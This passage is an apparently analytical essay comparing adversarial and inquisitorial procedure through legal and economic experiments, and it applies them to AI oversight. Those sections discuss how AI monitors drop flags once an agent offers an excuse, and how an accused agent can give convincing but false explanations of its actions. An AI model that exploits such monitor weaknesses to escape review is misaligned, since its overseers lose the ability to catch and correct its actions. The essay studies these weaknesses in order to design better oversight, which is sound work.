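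### Clinging to a first answer and abandoning it

There is better evidence on how models treat their own first answer when it isn't an accusation. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. The model then received advice attributed to another model, along with the adviser's stated accuracy, and chose again. Sometimes it could see its first answer, and sometimes the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx".

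The main model, Gemma 3 12B, changed its earlier answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see that answer, compared with 32.5% when it could not. When it could see the answer and the advice was blank, it never changed it. Some of this stability is reasonable, because a model that cannot see its earlier answer can give a different one by chance. But seeing the answer also made the model overconfident, by about 21 percentage points when the advice was blank. It was in effect counting the same evidence twice, because its earlier answer came from the same question and knowledge.

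To check that the model was not just copying, the researchers gave it the trivial task of picking the even number from a pair, then replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model dropped the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases, so it was clearly rereading the question. It still kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of cases, although the adviser sometimes endorsed it.

Kumaran and colleagues also found a bias in the opposite direction. Advice against the model's first answer moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule when the answer was hidden, and twice as far when it was visible. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. A fall 2.6 times as large would leave it at about 36%, and it would switch. When its answer was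 hidden and it had started out less than about 77% confident, Gemma usually switched even if the adviser was right only half the time, which is no better than a coin toss.

A monitor that has flagged an action might therefore uphold the flag if nobody objects, but drop it too easily once the agent offers an excuse. *The Follow-Up Effect* (2026) describes a similar weakness in AI models that approve or deny requests. They can favour an applicant's unverified claim when it arrives in a separate message. The result on latitudes may not extend to accusations, because a real review contains a log to check and often a reply from the accused. Most of the detailed results also come from a small 2025 model, although GPT-4o and o1-preview likewise kept their answers more often when they could see them.

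Models that investigate for longer can also stay with a wrong explanation after finding evidence against it. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), AI agents ran experiments to diagnose what was wrong with an organism. In 91% of sessions, the agent obtained evidence that could distinguish between the competing explanations, but only 30% of the diagnoses in those sessions were correct. One agent tested a suspected cause in three ways, found evidence against it, and blamed it anyway 14 experiments later. This is the closest parallel to a model persisting in its own accusation within a single session. However, weak reasoning could produce the same result. Finding out whether the agent's earlier suspicion was to blame would require giving the same experimental results to a fresh model.

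A fresh context might not help in every such case. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined AI judges that listed the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. When they ruled firmly on a claim with conflicting evidence, they had usually listed the opposing evidence themselves. The researchers also asked two of the judges in a fresh context whether the evidence was mixed, and the judges recognised this about as often as they had in their own lists. The judges had usually noticed the opposing evidence, so a remedy would have to change how they used it in the ruling.

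### Fresh contexts in practice

Some developers already separate the accusation from its review. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a system where one agent comments on code changes and a separate filter tries to disprove each comment. The filter is given less context than the agent because the designers expect a model with the same context to confirm its earlier conclusions. Like the second stage of Anthropic's classifier, the filter can delete accusations but not add them, and it may delete correct ones.

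*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a reviewer start from the requirements and the finished work, and be told that it did not write the code. It calls this role separation but not model independence, since the new session may have the same training biases as the one that wrote the code, or read the same misleading documents. Khullar and colleagues' results support the recommendation for a model reviewing its own actions, at least when it can recognise the fault. For a model reviewing its own accusation, the case for a fresh context rests mostly on the analogy with first answers. If the fresh context still contains the accusation, the model is exposed to the influence that Brown and colleagues measured.

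## Who gathers the evidence: one investigator or two opposed parties

A reviewer in a fresh context is not influenced by its earlier rulings, but it can judge only the evidence that somebody has collected. Supporters of adversarial procedure argue that rivalry between the parties brings out more of the relevant facts. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested this claim on 104 first-year law students.

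### Buying facts for a client or for the court

The students acted as lawyers in an invented criminal case. Two gambling partners, Adams and Zemp, had met in a tavern. Zemp knocked Adams down and threw something at him, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The only question was whether the stabbing was self-defence.

In five rounds, the students bought facts about the case from the experimenter. They paid in points, which they believed would affect their earnings, and each fact cost more than the last. Half the students were partisans, who represented one of the two men and expected more money if he won. The other half were neutrals, who had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers told each student which role the other lawyer had, and set the share of facts that favoured the student's side at 25%, 50% or 75%.

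| Facts favouring the student's side | Bought by partisans facing a partisan | Bought by neutrals working with a neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27.5 | 19.0 |
| 50% | 19.6 | 21.6 |
| 75% | 17.0 | 23.5 |

Partisans searched harder than neutrals when the facts were against them. Otherwise, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Lind and colleagues' explanation is that a neutral can stop once the facts seem clear, while a partisan with a weak case has to keep looking for facts that help.

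The students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Neutrals passed on roughly the mix they had found, but partisans left out almost everything that hurt their client. The researchers combined the students' choices into pairs to see what a judge would have received. In the table, the first number for a mixed pair is the partisan's share.

| Pair of lawyers | Balance of the facts found | Balance of the facts presented |
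|---|---|---|
| Two neutrals | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two neutrals | 25–75 | about 25–75 |
| Two partisans | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two partisans | 25–75 | about 36–64 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 25–75 | about 33–67 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 75–25 | 88–12 |

Two partisans made a lopsided case look closer than it was, and a rough calculation shows that this was mainly because the weaker side bought more facts. It bought 27.5, of which a quarter, or about 7, helped its case. The opponent bought 17, of which three quarters, or about 13, helped its own. If each side presented only the facts that helped it, the weaker side would supply 7 of 20, or 35%. If both had bought the same number, their one-sided selections would have cancelled out and the judge would have seen the actual 25–75 split.

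Lind and colleagues see a possible benefit in this. The first facts that turn up in a case may be an unlucky sample, and a system that helps whoever is behind protects that side against bad luck. But they acknowledge that if the facts are representative, the same tilt hides the strength of the other side's case. Their experiment can't show which happens more often, because the share of favourable facts stayed the same however many a student bought. In a real investigation, further searching might reveal that the first impression was wrong.

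The experiment counts against the claim that rivalry brings out more facts, since every kind of pair presented between 18 and 20 different facts on average, with no reliable difference between them. It also suggests a problem with having only one partisan, who gained roughly ten percentage points whichever side the evidence favoured. Lind and colleagues compare this arrangement to German criminal courts, where the defence lawyer is more partisan than the prosecutor, and think it suits a society that wants to give defendants a constant advantage.

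These findings come from groups of only eight to ten students, and no judge ruled on the case, so they concern the evidence and not the accuracy of verdicts. But economic theory offers some support for them. In *Adversarial Decision Making*, Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) modelled a court that must choose between two parties' interpretations of the evidence, and also found a bias towards the party with the less likely interpretation. The bias disappears as evidence accumulates or as the court gets better at comparing interpretations.

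The effect of one-sided selection also depends on how the facts are distributed. Suppose five pieces of evidence score +3, −1, −1, −1 and −1, where a positive score points to guilt. A neutral investigator who averages them gets −0.2, slightly in favour of innocence. If each side presents only its strongest piece, the judge weighs +3 against −1 and leans towards guilt. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares these two ways of using evidence and finds that neither is always better, because the parties' better information can make up for their selectiveness.

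Partisans may also misread what they find. In the 1973 experiment, partisans who faced another partisan passed on slightly more facts that hurt their own client. Lind and colleagues suspect that they mistook these facts for helpful ones, since the students who overrated their side's share of the evidence also tended to present more damaging facts. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues more generally that playing a partisan role leads people to interpret the evidence in their side's favor.

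### Why a single investigator might search only one side

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that two partisans can be cheaper to motivate than one neutral investigator, which gives an organisation a reason to hire them even if they distort the evidence. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate the model compactly in *Sequential Advocacy*.

Suppose a government must decide whether to cut a budget (A), raise it (B) or leave it alone (SQ, for status quo). There may be a good reason to cut it, written θA = −1, and there may be a good reason to raise it, written θB = 1. Each reason exists with probability α, independently of the other, and otherwise its θ is 0. The best decision depends on the sum:

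- θA + θB = −1: cut the budget
- θA + θB = 1: raise it
- θA + θB = 0: leave it alone, because there is no good reason for a change or because the two reasons cancel out

Looking for either reason takes an investigator K in effort. If the reason exists, the search finds proof of it with probability q, so a search succeeds with probability x = αq. Nobody can forge or hide proof. No outsider can verify effort or evidence, so the government can only tie the investigator's pay to the final decision, and the pay can't be negative.

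Take α = 0.5, q = 0.8 and K = 1, which makes x = 0.4. With two advocates, the government pays each of them only if it makes the decision that advocate argued for. This happens if the advocate finds proof and the opponent does not, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. To make the search worthwhile, the reward w must be at least

w = K / [x(1 − x)] = 1 / 0.24 ≈ 4.17

Each advocate then earns 1 on average, exactly the cost of the search, and the government pays 2 for a search of both sides.

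Suppose that a single investigator decides in advance how many sides to search, and receives the same 4.17 for either a cut or a rise. Searching one side nets 0.4 × 4.17 − 1 ≈ 0.67 on average. Searching both sides pays only if exactly one search succeeds, which has a probability of 0.48, so it nets 0.48 × 4.17 − 2 ≈ 0 on average. The investigator will therefore search only one side.

The second search can earn the reward if the first one failed, but it also destroys the reward if both succeed, because conflicting evidence leaves the budget unchanged. Its value to the investigator is

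x(1 − x)w − x²w − K = x(1 − 2x)w − K

With these numbers, the investigator would search both sides only if the reward rose to 12.5. The government would then pay 6 on average, three times what it would pay two advocates. If x is a half or more, no reward of this type works. Paying for an unchanged budget doesn't help either, because the investigator could collect that payment without searching.

This argument assumes that pay can depend only on the decision. The advantage of having two advocates disappears if the employer can check how thoroughly somebody searched and pay for that, or can eventually learn the right answer and reward it. The argument also assumes that the government pays both advocates. In many disputes each party pays for its own search, and Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, point out that investigations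 then depend on what each party can afford. They find that inquisitorial procedure may therefore be better, even though adversarial procedure achieves a given level of justice more cheaply.

Beniers and colleagues point out that if both advocates search at once and one finds proof early, the other can no longer win and can at best keep the budget unchanged. To keep that advocate searching, the government has to pay advocates when the budget stays unchanged, so it sometimes pays people who found nothing. It can avoid this by having one side search first and setting the second advocate's reward once the result is known. In the example, a reward of K/x = 2.5 is then enough for the second advocate. Budget negotiations often follow this order, with a ministry arguing for more money before the finance ministry looks for cuts. But searching in turn takes longer or leaves less time for each search.

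### What a judge can learn from silence

In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, advocates never hide evidence because they look only for evidence they would want to show. When parties do hide evidence, a judge can still learn something from what they fail to present. This inference is central to Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), which compares an arbitrator who investigates personally with one who only hears two opposed parties. In Shin's model, the adversarial procedure is strictly better even if the investigating arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, which determines who loses if nobody proves anything.

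In a simplified version, suppose that half of 1,000 defendants are guilty. The accuser discovers and can prove the truth in 80% of cases, and the defence in 40%. Both can hide proof but cannot forge it, so each shows it only when it helps its own case.

| What the judge hears | Guilty defendants | Innocent defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuser proves guilt | 400 | 0 |
| Defence proves innocence | 0 | 200 |
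| Silence from both | 100 | 300 |

When both sides are silent, three out of four defendants are innocent, because a well-informed accuser would usually have proved guilt if there had been any. A judge who puts the burden of proof on the accuser acquits the defendants in all 400 of these cases and is wrong about 100 of them. A neutral investigator who discovers the truth in 60% of cases, the average of the two parties' rates, has to guess in the remaining 40%, which is also 400 cases, and gets about 200 wrong.

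Shin's 1996 working paper of the same title attributes the advantage to increasing returns to a party's information, which make information more useful when one side has a lot of it than when both have a moderate amount. In the example, if the accuser's success rate rises from 80% to 90%, mistakes fall from 100 to 50. Raising the defence's rate from 40% to 50% doesn't reduce them, because the judge already acquits when both sides are silent.

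However, the judge must know which party is better informed. A judge who guesses after silence makes about 200 mistakes, no fewer than the investigator, and a judge who puts the burden of proof on the defence makes 300. If both parties discover the truth in 60% of cases, the judge learns nothing from silence, and the two procedures do equally well in this simplified version.

The result also depends on which kind of investigator the parties are compared with. An investigator who could use both parties' sources would fail to learn the truth only when both sources failed, in 20% × 60% = 12% of cases. Guessing in those 120 cases would produce about 60 mistakes, fewer than the adversarial procedure's 100. In practice, then, the choice between the procedures depends on whether a neutral investigator can obtain the information the parties have.

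Kim (2015), in *Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony*, works out what silence reveals when the evidence is imperfect. Suppose only the plaintiff has consulted an expert, and then presents nothing. The expert finds evidence with probability e, and the evidence points the right way with probability p. The judge can then update the odds that the defendant is in the right:

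odds after silence = odds before × [1 − e(1 − p)] / (1 − ep)

The plaintiff presents evidence only if it is favourable. The expert finds such evidence with probability ep if the plaintiff is in the right, but only e(1 − p) if the defendant is, so silence is more likely when the defendant is in the right. If the judge starts at even odds, with e = 0.8 and p = 0.9, the plaintiff's silence raises the probability that the defendant is right to 77%. If e is 0.2, it rises to only 54%, because the expert probably found nothing. When both sides have consulted equally good experts and both are silent, the two inferences cancel out.

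In Kim's model, a judge who hears the same experts directly decides more accurately than one who hears only what the parties choose to present. If the plaintiff's expert finds evidence for the defendant and the defendant's expert finds nothing, that evidence never reaches the judge, whereas a court-appointed expert would have reported it. However, the parties will sometimes pay for an expert when the court would not think it worth the cost.

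Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, find that cross-examination can increase mistakes, even though it is meant to expose hidden evidence. In their model, a cross-examiner tries to show that the other side withheld something, and sometimes makes an honest witness look dishonest. If the witness's own lawyer cannot ask further questions afterwards, cross-examination at first replaces some mistakes in the witness's favour with an equal number against the witness. The total then rises because a party that may lose even with good evidence invests less in finding it. Allowing the further questions reduces mistakes for any given evidence, but parties still have less reason to search.

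### When one side has a secret, and when the other has a clue

Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek published an experiment in 2000 to test whether the two procedures bring out a hidden fact. In each dispute, the party who deserved to lose knew a damaging fact. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled the search for facts and a passive referee decided. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the search and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the outcome.

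The better procedure depended on what the deserving party knew. When the damaging fact was private information, known only to the party who should lose, the inquisitorial version revealed it more often and led to more accurate decisions. When the parties' information was correlated, so that the deserving party had a clue about the other's secret, the adversarial version did better on both measures.

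A dispute over a used car illustrates the difference between private and correlated information. Suppose the seller knows that the car was in a serious crash, and the buyer knows only that it pulls to the left. The seller's information is private, and the buyer's lawyer has no particular reason to ask about a crash. If the buyer then finds a repair shop's receipt under the seat, the information becomes correlated. The receipt doesn't prove there was a crash, but the buyer can use it to work out what to ask and whom to call as a witness.

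A plausible explanation is that a party with a clue asks better questions than a referee without one, and the clue goes unused in an inquisitorial procedure if the party cannot direct the questioning. A party without a clue has no such advantage, and a referee who questions both sides freely may be more likely to find the secret. Real inquisitorial courts are less rigid than this version, and a German defence lawyer with a clue could follow it up at trial.

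Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, looked at the disputes in which the decisive fact never came out. Shin's judge would draw conclusions from the silence, but the people in the experiment did not reason that way. A 2004 version of the analysis found that inquisitorial decisions were more accurate in these disputes. This is a serious problem for applying Shin's model to human judges, because the adversarial advantage in the simplified example disappears when the judge only guesses after silence.

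Block and Parker also found that adversarial referees were more inclined to divide the disputed money equally. We would expect something similar from Dewatripont and Tirole's model, in which evidence from both sides leads to the middle option. An equal split is reasonable if both parties have a point, but in this experiment one party deserved to win, so an equal split gave half the money to the wrong party.

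### What rivalry costs

Two opposed parties may also spend more than the extra accuracy is worth. In a 2022 experiment, 234 students in Lausanne played doctors and patients. A doctor could pay to be careful, which lowered the chance of harming the patient from 50% to 10%. If harm occurred, the two could go to court over damages of 100 units. Each chose how much to spend on the case, and the higher spender won, except that the party in the right could win despite spending somewhat less.

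The head start, which represented the judge's own investigation, was 20 units in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial one. A careful doctor therefore won in the inquisitorial version unless the patient outspent the doctor by at least 70 units.

| | Adversarial | Inquisitorial |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending per person, no chance to settle | 53.1 | 40.6 |
| Average spending per person, after a failed settlement | 74.6 | 50.9 |
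| Cases settled, when settlement was possible | 51.0% | 43.5% |
| Predicted share of cases won by careful doctors | 52% | 75% |

Careful doctors won somewhat more often than predicted under both procedures, and more often under the inquisitorial one. Spending was also well above the predicted 40 and 15 units per person. The gap after failed settlements is harder to interpret, because the people who failed to settle may have been unusually combative.

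Much of the accuracy result came from the experiment's design, because nobody searched for evidence and the judge's contribution always favoured the party who was in the right. A judge who read an incriminating file and then looked for confirmation might favour the wrong party, and a larger contribution from the judge would then make the outcomes worse. The experiment is better evidence about spending, since it shows that people spend less on a dispute when their spending has less influence on the result.

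### Two models with one log, or one model with a secret

None of these experiments involved AI models, so applying them to AI oversight requires inference. Suppose two models read the same log, and one argues that the coding agent was wrong to delete the branches while the other defends the deletion. This is an extreme case of correlated information, because each model has everything the other has. If both understand the log, one of them will present any evidence it contains, and silence from both means only that the log contains no evidence for either side. In the simplified version of Shin's model, the judge then makes as many mistakes as a single investigator with the same log.

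Two models could still be useful if they search the log differently. A single model might stop at the delete command and never reach the user's earlier message authorising it. If Dewatripont and Tirole are right, a model rewarded during training whenever an AI judge upholds its flags would have no reason to look for that message. Rewarding the model for correct verdicts on logs with known faults would avoid this problem without a second model. A defending model would be useful where developers don't know the right answers, or where one model tends to stop searching early.

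A shared log also does not prevent correlated errors, which are mistakes that two models tend to make on the same items. If both models misinterpret the delete command, neither will present the correct interpretation.

If only the accused agent knows why it acted, it has private information, and the experiment by Block and his colleagues would support using an investigator who questions the agent directly. For example, the log may show which branches the agent deleted but not whether it thought the user meant the copies on the server. But the economic models described here assume that parties can't forge evidence. An agent may not even know why it acted, and it can give a convincing but false explanation, so Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier.

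If the developer has kept the agent's written reasoning from before the deletion, giving it to the accuser would move the case towards correlated information. A line describing the server branches as out of date would be a clue, like the receipt under the car seat, and the accuser would know what to ask. An investigator can also restart the agent from the same point with a clearer instruction and see whether it still deletes the branches, which no court can do with a defendant.

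## Whether opposed advocates correct a biased human judge

The parties who search for evidence usually also present it, and supporters of adversarial procedure think hearing both of them argue has a separate benefit. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, thought that anyone who hears a dispute soon recognises a familiar pattern in it and is tempted "to judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar". In his view, two opposed lawyers keep the judge from settling on one interpretation before seeing what is unusual about the case. If he was right, advocates could protect an accused person from a judge who expects guilt before the trial begins.

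### Fifty facts from one person or two

Thibaut, Walker and Allan Lind tested this claim in 1972. Damaska (1975), in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, and Diamond and Zeisel (1977), in *Book Review*, describe the experiment. College students acted as judges and had to decide whether a man who used force against an attacker in a tavern brawl had acted in lawful self-defence.

To create a bias, the researchers first read half the students a series of cases in which the same kind of action had mostly been unlawful. All the students then heard the same 50 short statements about the brawl, 25 suggesting that the man had acted lawfully and 25 that he had not. In the adversarial version, a student at a table marked "prosecution" announced the incriminating facts, and another at a table marked "defense" the exonerating ones. In the inquisitorial version, one person announced all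 50, still in two blocks. The researchers also varied which block came first.

The number of presenters made no significant difference to the verdicts of the students without the bias. The biased students found the man guilty significantly more often after hearing one presenter than after hearing two. Neither Damaska nor Diamond and Zeisel give the size of this difference, so it is unclear how much of the bias the second presenter removed.

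The difference was largest halfway through, when the biased students had heard only the incriminating facts. Both groups had by then heard the same statements from a single person. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what a partisan tells them because they expect it to be one-sided, but are less critical of a presenter who seems balanced. This would explain why the difference appeared before the defence had presented anything. It also fits Fuller's claim about judging too early. But the final verdict matters more than the halfway opinion, and the advantage of having two presenters had shrunk by the time students reached it.

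### Whether the verdicts were better

Damaska objected that the experiment did not measure accuracy, because the researchers had no independent way of telling whether the man had acted lawfully. They relied on the common belief that a judge who expects guilt makes more mistakes, but the students who followed their bias may have been the ones who judged correctly. Damaska also pointed out that a procedure can reduce false convictions without reducing the total number of errors, for example by raising the threshold for convicting.

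The method used to create the bias strengthens this objection. A series of similar cases that mostly turned out to be unlawful is evidence about how often such actions are unlawful. Suppose 75 in 100 are, and the facts presented in each case are evenly balanced. By Bayes' rule, a judge should then remain 75% sure of guilt. A judge who always convicts will be right in 75 cases, while one who ignores the earlier cases and tosses a coin will be right in about 50. If the series was representative, resisting the bias would have made the students less accurate. A court may still forbid this reasoning because it holds other people's behaviour against the accused.

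Evenly balanced facts also give any prior belief unusual influence. Damaska compared the student judges to Buridan's donkey, which stands between two equal haystacks and needs a push to move. He thought the number of presenters might have made no difference if the students had been told to convict only when guilt was beyond reasonable doubt.

His other main objection was that neither version resembled inquisitorial procedure, because the students only listened. They heard statements that they were apparently meant to accept as true, rather than witnesses whose honesty they might have doubted. Damaska therefore thought the experiment had compared two ways of summing up a case. Courts in continental Europe also let the two sides sum up against each other, so the result does not favour either system.

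The researchers had acknowledged that their judges were passive, but considered their version a "considerable movement" towards a pure inquisitorial model. This reply is unconvincing, because the active judge is what makes the inquisitorial system both useful and risky. An active judge can ask a question that neither lawyer wants to raise, but must first read about the case to know what to ask, which creates the risk that Schünemann studied.

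Diamond and Zeisel admired the experiments but thought the two versions differed more than real courts do, since real courts mix the two approaches. Comparing two extremes can't show which real system is better, particularly if the best arrangement lies between them. Diamond and Zeisel also doubted that college students could stand in for the general public, and wanted the researchers to repeat the work with more representative people.

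Damaska proposed a test of accuracy in which researchers would film a staged crime, such as a drunk driver killing someone, and list every fact a careful viewer could observe. People who had watched the film would then testify. Some judges would question them directly, others would listen to two lawyers do it, and half of each group would expect guilt from the start. The researchers could check each judge's findings against the film. The test would also show whether judges who question witnesses themselves make up for an early opinion by asking better questions.

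### What people consider fair

According to Diamond and Zeisel, Thibaut and Walker repeated their experiments in France, Germany and England. Finding the same effect abroad would show that it does not depend on familiarity with American trials. But it would not answer Damaska's objection, because an experiment repeated with the same fifty facts still has no correct verdict for comparison.

In the cross-country results that Diamond and Zeisel describe, students in all four countries preferred adversarial procedure, even where their own courts did not use it. *Reactions to Procedural Models for Adjudicative Conflict Resolution* reports the same general preference among 178 people in the United States, Britain, France and West Germany. About half of them imagined being the defendant and half the plaintiff.

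Another experiment examined what people liked about the procedure by having participants stand accused of business espionage in a simulated dispute. Their satisfaction rose by about the same amount when there were two lawyers instead of one, when the lawyer worked for the client instead of the court, and when the client chose the lawyer. Only the second lawyer made a difference to observers. In a separate experiment, a more active judge did not make the procedure seem less just.

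These preferences are not evidence of accuracy. *Procedure* (LaTour, Houlden et al., 1976) describes an earlier experiment in which some people knew the evidence favoured them, some knew it was against them, and some did not know. People with the evidence on their side liked inquisitorial procedures more than people with the evidence against them did. Those who did not know considered a procedure fair if they thought it helped the disadvantaged side while giving both sides a chance to speak.

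People can reasonably want such protection for themselves, but helping the side with less evidence can make the decision worse. In the experiment where law students bought facts, two partisans made a lopsided case look closer than it was. A procedure could therefore seem fairer for the same reason that it is less accurate. Defendants' acceptance of a court's decisions matters in its own right, but it is not evidence of which oversight procedure will make fewer mistakes.

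### What a role does to advocates

Even if advocates help a biased judge, taking a side can distort the advocates' own view of the evidence. Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, tested this on 149 students with a case about an employee accused of stealing money from a company safe. The students first rated how much similar facts would prove in everyday situations. For example, they judged whether someone was likely to have brought flowers for a colleague, given that a witness was 95% sure of having seen it.

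Each student then became an intern for either the prosecution or the defence, read the same evidence and spent twenty minutes outlining a speech. Afterwards, the students predicted how a real court would rule and received €5 if they were right. They also estimated the probability of guilt and rated the evidence again. The ratings ran from −500 to 500.

| | Prosecution interns | Defence interns |
|---|---|---|
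| Predicted a conviction | 64% | 50% |
| Average estimated probability of guilt | 66% | 50% |
| Change in rating of incriminating evidence | +10 | −55 |
| Change in rating of exonerating evidence | −125 | −16 |

The students mostly kept their original view of the evidence that helped their side and discounted the rest. This resembles Schünemann's inertia effect, although the students had not investigated anyone or made an earlier ruling. How often they looked at each side's evidence did not explain the difference in predictions.

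Engel and Glöckner conclude that the changed view of the evidence caused the different predictions. But the students rated the evidence again only after making their predictions, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit those predictions.

A larger reward did not remove the bias. In a second experiment with 92 students, a correct prediction gave a one-in-ten chance of winning €100. The students spent longer on their predictions, but 56% of the prosecution interns still predicted a conviction, compared with 40% of the defence interns. Neither experiment had enough participants to measure the gap precisely. Across both, 61% of the prosecution interns and 47% of the defence interns predicted a conviction, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The bias did not appear among the slower half of the students in either experiment, perhaps because thinking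 longer helps, or because less biased people take longer to decide.

Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested 391 law students, whose training in arguing both sides might be expected to help them resist such bias. In groups of three, they held mock Supreme Court arguments about an insider-trading case. One student argued for the government, one argued for the accused trader, and one acted as a judge. In most semesters, they received their roles no more than forty minutes before the end of the argument.

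More than half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who had argued for the trader. The student judges fell in between. The two groups of advocates cannot both have estimated the chances correctly, and Spamann had assigned their roles without regard to their opinions. The real Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so there is no ruling against which to check the student judges' predictions.

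Before some students made their prediction, Spamann also reminded them that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, but this had no detectable effect. He mentions an earlier bargaining experiment in which people overcame a similar bias after writing down the weaknesses of their own case. A specific task like this may work better than a general request to be neutral, though the two experiments differed in other ways.

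### Experts and witnesses who drift towards one side

A judge knows that lawyers are partisan and can discount their arguments. The same bias is harder to discount in an expert or a witness, who is supposed to be neutral. Murrie and colleagues tested experts for this bias in 2013 by paying 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give the offenders higher risk scores.

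Lawyers in real cases can also choose experts who already agree with them, so the experts a court hears may be further apart than those in the experiment. A judge who hears experts from both sides can allow for their drift if it is equal, but if only one side can afford an expert, the judge has nothing to compare that expert's score with. *The Adversarial Mindset* (Simon, Ahn and colleagues, 2020) argues that taking a side distorts how people see both sides, and that these distortions are connected. This may make it hard for experts to notice their own drift.

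Damaska warned that lawyers can also change what witnesses remember. A lawyer preparing a witness for trial usually hopes to hear a particular story, and the witness may unknowingly fill gaps in memory with details that fit it, then sincerely believe the resulting account in court. Two experiments with about a hundred students in total support this concern. The students watched a film of a fight, and a student playing a partisan or neutral lawyer then interviewed them. A week after seeing the film, students interviewed by a partisan lawyer gave testimony that favoured that lawyer's client.

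Cross-examination might expose some of these distortions. It is less likely to work on a witness who is honestly mistaken, and Damaska points out that it can also make reliable testimony look doubtful.

### Who speaks last

The order in which opposed advocates present their evidence can affect the verdict. In American federal trials, the prosecution makes its closing speech first, the defence answers, and the prosecution may then reply. German law gives the defendant the last word. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, tested the effect of order using the case of the company safe.

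In the larger of their two experiments, 332 people read the same facts, with the incriminating ones first, the exonerating ones first, or the two mixed throughout. Midway through, about half had to say which verdict they were leaning towards. The table gives the researchers' estimates for that group.

| Order of the facts | Leaned towards guilt halfway | Estimated probability of guilt at the end | Convicted |
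|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first, exonerating last | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| Mixed | 27% | 60% | 45% |
| Exonerating first, incriminating last | 12% | 64% | 58% |

The order of the facts changed the conviction rate by 25 percentage points, and the evidence that came last counted most. The group that had leaned most towards guilt became the least likely to convict. Engel and colleagues say that people corrected for the bias in their early opinions, but correction alone should have left all three groups with the same conviction rate. People either overcorrected or gave too much weight to what they had read last.

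Stating an early opinion had no detectable effect on the average verdict. Within each group, people who had leaned towards guilt ended up surer of it, but they may have found the case stronger from the start, like the Swedish judges who ordered detention.

Engel and colleagues recommend giving the defendant the last word, to prevent false convictions. But they had calculated that the evidence in the version of the case used for their first experiment made guilt more than 99.9% probable, and three of the four German judges who ruled on a similar version for Engel and Glöckner would have convicted. If the employee was guilty, putting the exonerating facts last made a false acquittal more likely. A society may want a fixed order that favours the defendant, but such an order changes the judge's threshold for convicting and does not make the judge better at telling guilty defendants from innocent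 ones.

The effect is not limited to students. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) gave summaries of six real criminal cases to 40 Polish judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training. Each summary had an incriminating half and an exonerating half. Participants considered the suspect guiltier when the incriminating half came last. The four groups did not differ significantly, but with so few prosecutors and attorneys, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

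For some suspects, participants also gave a rating after reading only the first half. This pushed their final rating further toward the second half, which is the opposite of the inertia effect. However, the Polish participants had read only half of a short summary when they gave their first rating, while Bandilla's judges had a complete file. An opinion based on a few paragraphs may be easier to reverse.

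Other researchers have found an advantage for the side that goes first, and Engel and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as mixed. Participants in the Engel study also saw each fact only once, whereas real trials repeat the important facts several times. A judge therefore can't safely assume that either position is always better. Alternating between the two sides is a sensible precaution, because then neither side presents its whole case first or last.

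### When the court can't tell which account is better

Using two advocates also creates a problem that changing the order can't solve, because each chooses how to interpret the evidence for the judge and may gain by exaggerating. In the model by Froeb and colleagues, an account further from the most likely interpretation is less likely to win, but the party gains more if it wins.

For example, suppose the evidence best supports damages of €20,000, and the court must choose either the plaintiff's figure or the defendant's. The defendant proposes €10,000. If the plaintiff asks for €30,000, both figures are equally far from the best estimate, so the court chooses each half the time and awards €20,000 on average. If the plaintiff instead asks for €60,000 and the court cannot tell that this is less plausible, it still chooses each figure half the time. The average award rises to €35,000, so the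 plaintiff gains by exaggerating.

A court that is better at comparing accounts removes this incentive. If it accepts the claim for €60,000 only one time in ten, the average award falls to €15,000, and the plaintiff would do better to ask for €30,000. So advocates are most likely to mislead a court on questions it finds hard to judge, where it also most needs their help.

### Where the benefit comes from

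Adversarial procedure usually combines two presenters, some turn-taking between them, and a judge who has not investigated the case. The experiments support these features to different degrees, and a court could adopt one without the others.

The best evidence for a second presenter is still the 1972 experiment. Both versions used the same facts in two blocks, so the order of the facts cannot explain why biased students convicted less often after hearing two people. The second presenter may have helped, or the sign on the prosecutor's table may have been enough to make the students wary. The effect appeared only among students who already expected guilt, and nobody showed that their verdicts became more accurate.

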